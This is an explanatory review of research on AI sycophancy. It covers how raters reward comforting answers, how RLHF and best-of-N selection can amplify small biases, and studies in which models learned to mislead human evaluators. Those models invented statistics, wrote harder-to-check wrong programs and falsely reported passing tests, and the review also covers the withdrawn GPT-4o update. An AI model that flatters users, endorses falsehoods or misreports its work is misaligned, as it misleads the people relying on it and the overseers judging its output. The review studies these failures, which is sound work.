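The crowdworkers who rated replies to misconceptions in Sharma's study had not written the users' messages and would never act on the replies. Many real ratings come from the person who asked the question, such as a user who asks whether they were wrong to shout at a friend and then clicks thumbs up or down on the answer. That user probably hopes to hear that they were right. If such hopes increase the preference for comforting answers, developers could reduce it by having independent raters judge the same answers.

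In several recent experiments, people rated assistants that agreed or disagreed with them. The main experiments did not have users and independent raters judge the same answers, so they provide only indirect evidence on this question.

### What "49% more often" means

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorse what users have done, and report that the models did so "49% more often than humans". Scientific American interpreted this as a ratio in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, describing a chatbot as 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user's view.

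The figure is a difference in percentage points. A table in the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), shows that human advisers endorsed the user's actions in 39.1% of requests for personal advice, while the models' rates ranged from 77.2% to 94.3%. The models averaged 87.4%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. A rate only 49% higher than the human one would be about 58%.

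A second dataset contains 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The posts were selected so that the human endorsement rate is zero, so the ratio between the two rates can't be calculated. In a third dataset, of statements about potentially harmful actions, the models endorsed 47%. The headline number is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47.

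The rates for advice and harmful actions count only replies that explicitly took a side. On the advice requests, this leaves out 57% to 86% of each model's replies and 68.5% of the human ones. Across all replies to these requests, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user 39% of the time and humans 12%, while two of the smaller models did so about as rarely as humans. These rates describe finished models, so they don't show that users' ratings made the models agreeable.

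### Rating a verdict on one's own conduct

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers told one to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as morally unacceptable. Both had to remain polite and empathetic.

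Participants rated the quality of the response on a seven-point scale:

| Whose conflict | Participants | Extra quality rating for taking the user's side | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, with the tone also varied | 804 | +0.64 | 0.30 to 0.97 |
| Imagined, with the supposed author also varied | 801 | +0.90 | 0.56 to 1.25 |
| Participant's own | 800 | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |

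The comfort premium was smallest when the conflict was the participant's own, although the intervals overlap. If a personal stake greatly increased the premium, it should have been largest there. This is only weak evidence against the importance of a stake, because the experiment with real conflicts also used a long chat instead of a single reply, and its conflicts were more ambiguous than the Reddit ones. Participants in the first two experiments also imagined themselves as the person at fault, so they were not quite independent raters.

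The width of the third interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the agreeing version would be higher than one of the disagreeing version about 59% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, that is a lead of 0.37, close to the premium of 0.4 in the earlier model. But some of this lead may come from people's dislike of being condemned. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

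A friendlier tone doesn't seem to explain the preference. The first experiment included warm, informal versions of both replies, and the tone had no significant effect on ratings of quality. Participants also didn't often recognise the agreement as flattery, and those who mistook it for impartial judgement had no reason to penalise it. In their written comments, 7% of those who talked to the agreeing version called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the disagreeing version.

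People recognise sycophancy when a questionnaire asks about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than chatbots designed not to be. They also seemed to trust a chatbot less when they found it obsequious, while uncritical agreement had no clear relationship with trust. Obsequiousness may therefore reduce people's approval of an assistant somewhat, even when agreement does not.

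The conversations also changed what people believed. Participants who talked to the agreeing version about their own conflict rated themselves about one point more "in the right", on a seven-point scale, than those who talked to the other version. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. When they rated the assistant, some were judging it by a belief the conversation had just strengthened.

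### An accurate assistant that people liked less

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation but left out the default assistant, which is what most people use. Naveed and Fain (2026) included it in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They used hidden instructions to give GPT-5.4-mini three personas and compared these with a baseline that had no persona. The objective persona put accuracy first and disagreed where appropriate, but had to remain respectful. The soft-sycophantic persona looked for reasons why the user might be right and criticised gently. The hard-sycophantic persona put agreement ahead of accuracy.

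The researchers measured accuracy under pressure by asking each version questions from TruthfulQA while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test without this pressure, so the instructions mainly changed how easily the user could argue the model into a wrong answer.

In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals with one of the four versions. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated the assistant on five-point scales. The last two columns give each version's advantage over the objective persona.

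| Version | Final accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants also trusted the objective persona about half a point less than the baseline. But the two sycophantic personas did no better than the baseline, and their satisfaction ratings were slightly but not significantly lower. The baseline already agreed with users' stated views on 72% to 80% of questions in three tests, and its average satisfaction rating of 4.41 out of 5 left little room for improvement. People may want a certain amount of agreement and not care about more. Ratings would then push a blunt assistant towards ordinary agreeableness without rewarding extreme flattery.

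The contrast between accuracy and approval is less direct than it looks in the table, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in conversations about policy, where there was often no correct answer. A participant discussing plastics had little chance to catch the hard-sycophantic persona abandoning a fact, so the persona's ratings do not show that people would forgive it for doing so.

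People may also have disliked the objective persona's tone. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately from agreement, so they say they cannot tell whether people disliked the tone or the disagreement. The persona left people less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the baseline, and some participants may have found that unpleasant even if the criticism was fair. Validation does seem to matter in political conversations, though. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, and according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, validation drove participants' enjoyment.

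### Choosing one assistant out of three

Most people in these experiments rated one assistant without seeing the alternative. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people instead described a personal situation they wanted advice on and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled assistants in random order. One assistant agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged their reasoning. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed with them.

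The test statistic in the paper implies that the other two assistants received 125 and 102 votes, compared with 273 for the sycophantic one. If people choose in proportion to fixed scores, as an extension of the Bradley–Terry rule assumes, the sycophantic assistant would beat either rival about 70% of the time, a lead of 0.8 to 1.0. But the two rivals may have split the votes of people who dislike flattery. If all of them would have backed a single rival, the sycophantic assistant would have won only 54.6% of the votes, a lead of about 0.2. The result is therefore consistent with anything from a small premium to a large one.

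People who chose the sycophantic assistant tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. In a separate study of 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared ratings of the sycophantic and neutral assistants on four kinds of support. The sycophantic one scored 0.73 standard deviations higher for validation and 0.54 higher for emotional support, but only 0.07 higher for practical advice and new perspectives, a difference that was not statistically significant.

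This suggests that users can enjoy reassurance without mistaking it for information. A general rating may still mix the two. In a three-week study, participants had 12 conversations about unwise things they were considering or had already done. Participants who used a sycophantic assistant rated the conversations as more helpful than did those who used a neutral or challenging one. Developers also use the word "helpful" in their instructions to raters. Participants didn't seem to learn to discount the flattery with regular use, since the sycophantic assistant's lead in making them feel understood grew over the three weeks.

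The neutral assistant was a fairer comparison than one that condemned the user, but an imperfect one. Ibrahim and colleagues produced its replies by having a model write an answer and then removing validating language in a second step. That step may have removed some sympathy along with the agreement, and people could have missed the sympathy more than the agreement.

### Sharing the user's error or wishing to be kind

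Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favour false agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They measure the preference for false agreement using pairs of answers in which one endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair they compute log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters prefer the endorsement, and then take the average. If the average is positive, a reward model that fits the ratings exactly will, on average, score endorsement above correction.

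They suggest two reasons why raters might favour the endorsement. A rater may share the user's error and think the correction is wrong, or may know that the user is wrong and still choose the answer that seems kinder.

When a prompt sincerely states a false belief, its author is likely to give worse ratings than independent raters would. The author holds the belief, while independent raters hold it only about as often as other people do. Suppose that raters who share the error choose the response that endorses it 80% of the time, and raters who know better choose it 25% of the time. The author then chooses it 80% of the time. Independent raters choose it 36% of the time if one in five shares the error, and 64% of the time if seven in ten do. They choose it half the time when about 45% of them share the error.

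Independent raters would therefore help much more with unusual errors than with popular ones. For example, a novelist may believe that their weak chapter is brilliant, but hardly anyone else has a reason to believe it. Independent raters should be most useful for claims like this, provided they can judge a chapter.

A rater can want to be kind even to a stranger, so if kindness is the main cause, replacing the author with an independent rater may change little.

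The evidence for both routes is indirect, and Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. Sharma's independent raters chose falsehoods more often when the misconceptions were harder, as we would expect if they shared more of those errors, but nobody asked them what they believed. For kindness, Shapira and colleagues cite the 2023 regression, in which a response's agreement with the user predicted that raters would prefer it, even with truthfulness held constant. That regression did not include the raters' own beliefs either, so it fits both explanations. The cancer patients who preferred the more hopeful doctor offer some support for kindness, since they were watching someone else's consultation, but they had advanced cancer too and may have imagined themselves in the patient's place.

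Assistants already treat authors more gently. When users told Naveed and Fain's baseline assistant that they had written a piece, its feedback became more positive in 79.5% of non-tied comparisons, compared with 45.6% when they said they had not written it. This difference could have come from training on authors' ratings or from training on ordinary text, in which people are usually more tactful when speaking to the author.

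*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two kinds of rater, though it did not study flattery. It compared users' ratings of their own conversations with those of outside raters. When the outside raters split between a majority and a lone dissenter, the user agreed with the dissenter in 37% of conversations. This suggests that outside raters are an imperfect substitute for users, but it doesn't show that users are more lenient. They may also rate differently because they know what they were looking for, which an outsider has to guess.

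Neither of the two routes quite covers a rater's own wish to be reassured. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the reply "You did what's right for you." The reply contradicts the user's stated belief, so a measure of agreement would miss the reassurance. The user may reward the reply because they hope it is true, even if they didn't believe it beforehand. An independent rater doesn't have that hope, though they may still find the reply kind.

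Independent raters could also catch some errors that no user can see. Naveed and Fain gave their assistants 1,591 pairs of stories that described the same conflict from opposite sides. The hard-sycophantic persona told both sides that they were not at fault in 63% of pairs, compared with 25% for the baseline. Each user would see only a favourable verdict, but a rater who read both conversations would notice that the assistant had supported both sides.

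### From agreement to false reassurance

None of the ratings in these experiments came from someone who knew that the agreeable answer was false. The Reddit verdicts reflect a community's opinion, the real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, and the policy questions were open to debate. The results are evidence that people rate comforting answers higher in conversations about their own conduct and opinions, but they provide very little evidence about how much users lower their ratings when they notice a lie.

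False reassurance sometimes does the user little harm at first. Someone who is wrongly told they need not apologise may lose a friend, but probably only after rating the conversation. By contrast, a user whose program still fails two tests has a strong interest in knowing that, and can often find out within minutes. Having a stake can therefore make a rater more careful as well as more hopeful.

In the earlier model, suppose that the user who asked for the repair has a comfort premium of 1.0, because they badly want it to be finished, but that 60% of such users run the program and notice the lie. With a penalty of 2 for a lie that is noticed, the false report wins 45% of comparisons. Independent raters with a premium of only 0.4 and a detection rate of 10% choose it 56% of the time, so the users give better training data even though they want good news more. A user who asks whether a mole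 looks harmless may want reassurance just as badly but have no way to check the answer. At a detection rate of 10%, the false answer then wins 68% of the time, and a dermatologist with no stake in the answer would be a much better rater.

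## How optimisation can enlarge a small rating bias

RLHF makes high-scoring answers more probable; it doesn't reproduce the proportions of raters' choices. A false test report that wins 56% of comparisons has only a slight advantage in score, but under strong optimisation pressure the trained assistant can learn to give false reports much more often than true ones.

### How training reweights answers

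Shapira and colleagues start from the usual goal of the last step of RLHF. The developer wants answers with a high average reward from a model that stays close to the base model, meaning the model as it was before this step. Training therefore tries to maximise:

average reward − (1/β) × KL

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the base model's. β is the optimisation pressure, and a larger β makes moving away cheaper. This problem has an exact solution:

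trained probability of an answer = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

In this ideal form, training multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by a weight, w = exp(β × reward), then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the average of w over the base model's answers. Training therefore only reweights answers that the base model could already produce.

Now let g be 1 for a comforting falsehood and 0 for any other answer, so that the average of g is the share of comforting falsehoods. After training, that share is the average of g × w divided by the average of w. Subtracting the original share gives:

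change in share = [average(g × w) − average(g) × average(w)] / average(w)

The numerator is the covariance of g and w, which is positive when comforting falsehoods tend to have larger weights than other answers. The denominator is always positive, so the share of comforting falsehoods grows exactly when the covariance is positive. This holds whatever the reason for the larger weights, even if the falsehoods score well only because they are better written.

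With just two kinds of answer, the formula becomes simpler. Let p be the falsehoods' starting share, m₁ their average weight and m₀ the average weight of honest answers:

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / average(w)

The kind with the higher average weight gains at the expense of the other.

### The false test report under pressure

When one rater in ten noticed the lie, raters preferred the false "all tests pass" in about 55.6% of comparisons, or five times for every four they rejected it. A reward model that fits those choices scores the false claim 0.22 higher, which corresponds to the same five-to-four ratio because exp(0.22) is about 1.25.

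Suppose that 20 of every 100 reports from the base model are comforting falsehoods, and that each honest report has a weight of 1. At β = 1, each falsehood has a weight of 1.25, so the falsehoods have a total weight of 25 and the honest reports 80. The falsehoods' share rises to 25/105, or 24%. At β = 10, each falsehood has a weight of 1.25 to the power of 10, or about 9.3. Their total weight is then 186, and their share is 70%.

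If half the raters notice the lie, it wins only 38% of comparisons, and the same pressure almost eliminates it:

| Pressure β | Share of falsehoods if 10% of raters notice | If 50% notice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 24% | 13% |
| 2 | 28% | 9% |
| 5 | 43% | 2% |
| 10 | 70% | 0.2% |

These figures are based on the falsehood having the same average lead on every request. Individual scores can vary without changing the result if they vary in the same way for both kinds of answer, but the result does change if the average lead differs between requests. If falsehoods lead by 0.62 on half the requests and trail by 0.18 on the other half, the average lead is still 0.22. At β = 10, however, they would make up 99% of answers to the first half and 4% of answers to the second, or about 52% overall instead of 70%.

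A β of 10 is not extreme. Developers usually set 1/β, the penalty for drifting. Ouyang and colleagues got the best human scores for InstructGPT with a penalty of about 0.01 to 0.02, or a β of 50 to 100. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested penalties from 0.1 down to 0.002 with a method that trains the assistant directly on choices. The smallest penalty gave the best answers even on a separate "gold" rating, peaking at 1,122 points compared with 357 for the largest. Developers therefore have good reason to use a small penalty, even if some kinds of answer get worse.

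However, values of β used in real training can't be looked up directly in the table, because β depends on the units of the reward and training usually stops before it reaches the ideal solution.

### Keeping the best of several answers

Best-of-N follows a similar rule. Let U be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability U^(N−1). Shapira and colleagues show that:

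change in share = N × covariance of g and U^(N−1)

This formula doesn't assume ideal training, because best-of-N doesn't train the assistant. It also shows how much the top scores matter. With N = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile outscores the other 15 86% of the time. An answer at the 90th percentile does so 21% of the time, and a median answer almost never does.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If every false report scored even slightly higher than every honest one, best-of-16 would choose a false report whenever the draws included one, which happens 97% of the time when 20% of reports are false. Normally the scores of the two kinds overlap. If each kind's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and false reports score 0.22 higher on average, best-of-16 raises their share from 20% to only about 27%. The effect of a small bias therefore depends on how much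 else affects the score.

### Which comparisons teach the bias

A reward model can learn directly to prefer falsehoods only from mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses a false claim and the other corrects it. Shapira and colleagues therefore average the log-odds of raters' choices over those pairs alone. The result equals the mean difference in score between the two answers if the Bradley–Terry rule describes the raters' choices exactly.

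This means that the small headline gaps in the Meta study are not enough to show that a dataset is harmless, because most of the comparisons behind them were not mixed pairs. If inappropriate agreement always won mixed pairs at the average rates in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, about 58% in HH-RLHF and 55% in Chatbot Arena, a β of 10 would raise its share from 20% to 86% and 65% respectively. At Community Alignment's rate of 50%, the share would stay at 20%. These conversions are rough because the statistic averages log-odds, not win rates.

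Comforting falsehoods can win most of their comparisons with honest answers and still have a lower average score. Suppose nine in ten falsehoods are plausible and win 60% of these comparisons, while one in ten is absurd and wins 1%. Falsehoods then win 54% overall. But if a falsehood's score is its log-odds of beating an honest answer, the plausible ones score 0.41 and the absurd ones −4.6, for an average of about −0.09. Honest answers score 0 on this scale, so weak optimisation makes falsehoods less common.

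In this example, however, the protection disappears once β exceeds about 0.1. Training quickly removes the absurd falsehoods, and then the plausible ones become more common. Raters who reject only absurd falsehoods may therefore end up with an assistant that tells plausible ones. At β = 10, falsehoods would rise from 20% of answers to 93%, and nearly all of them would be plausible.

Exceptional answers can also reduce the share of falsehoods, as Shapira and colleagues show with a similar construction. Suppose every falsehood scores 1, while honest answers score 0 except for one in ten that scores 3. Falsehoods score higher on average, and at β = 0.5 their share rises from 20% to 23%. At β = 2 it falls to 4%, because the few outstanding honest answers now have most of the weight. An honest report that explains the two failures and suggests a fix might be one of these outstanding answers.

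The statistic is less reliable when no set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices, for instance because the raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which raters' bias towards agreement is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model scores agreement 0.07 lower on average. They prove that a large enough bias still gives agreement the higher score. If all the win rates lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model misses them by two percentage points on average, the guarantee requires a bias above 0.22, which is the whole lead in the test-report example. A smaller bias may still give agreement the higher score, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

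### Where the base model starts

The factor p(1 − p) in the formula is close to zero when the base model almost always gives one kind of answer. A model that is sure of a fact, whatever the user thinks, therefore has little room to change. The next table applies the lead of 0.22 to different starting shares:

| Falsehoods in the base model | At β = 1 | At β = 5 | At β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
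| 1% | 1.2% | 3% | 9% |
| 20% | 24% | 43% | 70% |
| 50% | 56% | 75% | 90% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines the same dependence at β = 1, where an answer's new share is proportional to its base share times the share of raters who favour it. If the base model splits 99 to 1 between two answers and the raters split evenly, the trained model still splits 99 to 1. The paper treats this as a defect because the trained model doesn't reflect the raters' even split. It would be a safeguard against comforting falsehoods if the base model started out honest.

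The safeguard weakens under strong optimisation. In the ideal formula, a β of 50 would raise even a 0.1% share to about 99%. Actual training might never reach that share, since a model that produces one falsehood in a thousand answers gives the reward model few to reward. Best-of-16 can select a falsehood only when one appears among the 16 draws, which happens about 1.6% of the time at that starting share.

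### Tilt in public reward models

The theory does not establish how often real reward models score agreement above correction. Shapira and colleagues measured this using questions from general-knowledge and mathematics tests, with a user's opinion added. In some, the user suggested an answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenged the assistant's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

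For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under a hidden instruction to support the user and 64 under a hidden instruction to be accurate and to correct mistakes. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the supportive answers scored higher on average. The rate was similar for three reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant.

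The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts. If the scores for agreeing and correcting answers vary in the same way, and the reward models favour agreement on 35% of requests, very strong optimisation would leave the assistant agreeing on about those 35%. An assistant that began by agreeing 20% of the time would get worse, while one that began at 50% would improve.

Shapira and colleagues note that the hidden instructions may also have made the agreeing answers sound more encouraging or assertive, and they did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contained no false belief to correct. One asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, and the paper also lists a template in which the user suggests the correct answer. If the count includes those prompts, part of the tilt towards agreement is warranted.

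*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares reward models' preferences with people's, and its results for flattery differ from those for vagueness and jargon. The researchers rewrote answers to 100 questions that expressed an opinion, adding effusive agreement. People preferred the flattering version about half the time, and four reward models did so at a similar or slightly lower rate. But the reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the individual pairs, so they had not learned when people liked flattery.

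Three commercial models used as judges preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaced human raters with such judges could therefore introduce a much larger bias than the one they hoped to remove. An 80% win rate corresponds to a reward lead of about 1.4, which at β = 1 is enough to raise the share of flattering answers from 20% to 50%.

All these measurements concern agreement or flattery. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) comes closer to measuring a preference for comfort, because it scores single words as replies to a prompt. Words with positive emotional associations scored higher, and in eight of ten reward models the score was more sensitive to differences among positive words than among negative ones. But the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, so positive words were fitting answers. Nobody has yet run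 the equivalent test on true and false accounts of how a task turned out.

### Whether behaviour moves as predicted

Shapira and colleagues next divided the prompts by whether the reward model had scored agreement or correction higher, and ran best-of-N with a different assistant. As N increased, the assistant agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less often on the others, as the theory predicts. The assistant also agreed more often overall after reinforcement learning.

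The best-of-N result shows that a bias in a reward model's scores, measured on one model's answers, can predict how selection will change another model's answers. It does not test the whole chain from raters to assistant, because the researchers collected no new ratings and used the same reward model to measure the bias and to select the answers.

In an earlier experiment, Papadatos and Freedman (2024, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*) asked an assistant to comment on 300 poems. The user said they really liked the poem, said they really disliked it, or gave no opinion. The researchers selected answers with a public reward model trained on human and synthetic preferences. As N rose to 32, the feedback depended more on the user's stated opinion. This could mean harsher comments for users who disliked a poem as well as kinder ones for users who liked it, so the result isn't a measure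 of comfort. A penalty on sycophancy reversed the trend, and Shapira and colleagues later derived a similar penalty from their theory.

When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against AI judges, a bias grew during training. The gap in inappropriate agreement between models trained on attractive values and models trained on their opposites was 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 at the end, with no sign of levelling off. But the final gap raised the odds by only about 13%, whereas a β of 10 in the worked example multiplied them by more than nine.

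Open models trained in the ordinary way are a harder test of the theory. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished agreeing from disagreeing answers in each of their three model families. In all three, the chosen answers in the preference data showed more of this pattern than the rejected ones. On the simplest reading of the theory, preference training should have made every model more sycophantic, but scores rose in only four of the nine comparisons.

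Some of the models had little room to change because, after supervised fine-tuning, they already sided with the user on 80% to 92% of the opinion questions. The one that started at 92% stayed there. This limit can't explain the results when users pushed back against correct answers. Scores on that test started between 51% and 61%, and preference training lowered them in two of the three families. The internal pattern came from opinion questions, so it may be a poor guide to what models learn from the data about disputed facts.

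Rewards that involve no preference for agreement can have a similar effect. OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion questions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that used verifiable rewards. The covariance formula allows for this because it applies to any reward that happens to be higher when the model agrees.

The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and a model flexible enough to reach the exact solution, which may also explain part of the mismatch. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which follows a systematic shift in raters' choices through the same stages, notes that the actual change depends on the model's capacity, the training procedure and how rewards vary across answers. A developer who knows only that raters chose a falsehood 56% of the time can't use the formula to predict whether the finished assistant will lie in 24% of its reports or 70%.

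## What happened when models were trained on human approval

The amplification theory predicts that training on biased ratings can make falsehoods more common. Several groups have tested this by training models on approval and then checking the models' claims. Few of these experiments used human raters throughout, and a later review found serious bugs in the best-known one.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

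Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

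The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a third, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with about 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. The substitute's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

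People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators hired through Upwork had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
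|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and still made more mistakes, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason.

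The trained reading model invented statistics and quotations that evaluators found persuasive. It also argued consistently for its answer, whereas the earlier version sometimes changed sides halfway through. After training, wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but 26.8% of the problem's official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's attempt.

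The earlier model of the rater's choice treated the detection rate as fixed, but here training lowered it. The rate fell from about 70% to 52% if we count every wrong program that evaluators didn't approve as detected, which is generous to the evaluators because some were only unsure. With a comfort premium of 0.4 and a penalty of 2, a comforting falsehood would then win 37% of comparisons instead of 30%, so a developer who collected fresh ratings after training would get less reliable ones.

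### The bugs in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and concluded that much of the effect may come from bugs. In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument without the passage, so they could score how convincing an argument sounded but not whether the passage supported it.

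The model being trained saw only the beginning of each passage, because the code cut passages off after about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them lacked enough information to settle the question. Without that information, a model can do little except guess and make the guess sound good. When the researchers reran the original training, the models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

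The code for the programming task had a milder version of this problem. It cut off about 35% of the prompts and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense programs, which people find harder to read. So some of the apparent obfuscation could have come from the length limit rather than the reward for passing easy tests.

They then reran the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model. With the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. Next, they gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

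In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline may therefore have depended on the older model or its prompts as well as on the missing text. They did not test the changes to the model and the prompts separately.

They also did not repeat the human evaluations, so nobody measured whether the repaired model's wrong answers, still 28% of the total, had become more convincing. They did not rerun the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment either. A single run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

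Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators cannot check long articles in the time they have. They also argued that training software often shortens inputs and that they had not asked the model to deceive anyone, through either the rewards or the prompts. Chandna and colleagues object that Wen's paper never mentioned these limits and that judges in the earlier study it followed had other sources of information.

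The reply has some merit. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so evaluators with three minutes could not read all of it either. But they could look up a quotation, which the reward models could not. And a model that never sees the relevant text cannot earn its reward by being right. In practice, a developer's model can usually raise its score at least partly by improving its answers, as the repaired model did.

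### What survives the critique

The human verdicts still hold for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. They show that a model can learn to persuade from a reward that doesn't measure truth, and that it can also persuade people who took no part in the training. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where the model usually has the information it needs.

The programming result is better supported. About two thirds of the prompts reached the model in full, and its reward came from running real tests, though only the two easiest. But nobody has repeated the training without the length limits, so the 18-point rise in approval of wrong programs remains uncertain.

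Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and approval of their wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the persuasion, at least for programs. The comparison is weaker for reading, because rewarding only the chosen answer did nothing to improve the arguments. Evaluators often found these arguments unconvincing and reported being unsure.

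Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval gives models an incentive to mislead. They doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is when the approval comes from annotators, people a company hires and instructs to judge answers. They consider user feedback different, and say it has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

### Mixed results with Claude 2's reward model

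In 2023, Sharma and colleagues also optimised answers against Claude 2's reward model, which was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They used best-of-N sampling, generating up to 32 answers to each prompt with an earlier Claude model and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. They then measured whether feedback on an argument depended on the user liking it, whether a user's suggested answer changed the model's accuracy, and whether the model repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

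Under best-of-N sampling, choosing the reward model's top-scored response from a larger set made the model less likely to follow users' suggested answers or repeat their mistakes about poems. The reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 used the same reward model, but during that training the model gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. The two procedures also used different prompts and starting models, so it is unclear why they had opposite effects on repeated mistakes.

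The researchers improved the reward model's choices without collecting new ratings. Before each conversation, they added a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The answers the model then selected were consistently less sycophantic. It had apparently learned something about truthfulness that it didn't fully use by default.

A harder test used 4,096 answers to each misconception, all from a model told to agree with the user. On the most difficult misconceptions, the reward model picked an answer that endorsed the falsehood about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have done so only when no truthful answer was available, which was about 25% of the time. So when a truthful answer was available, the reward model still chose a false one about two thirds of the time. The test shows how the reward model can fail when it selects one answer from thousands,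 but it does not measure how often Claude 2 misled its users.

### Thumbs-up clicks in ChatGPT

The clearest case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

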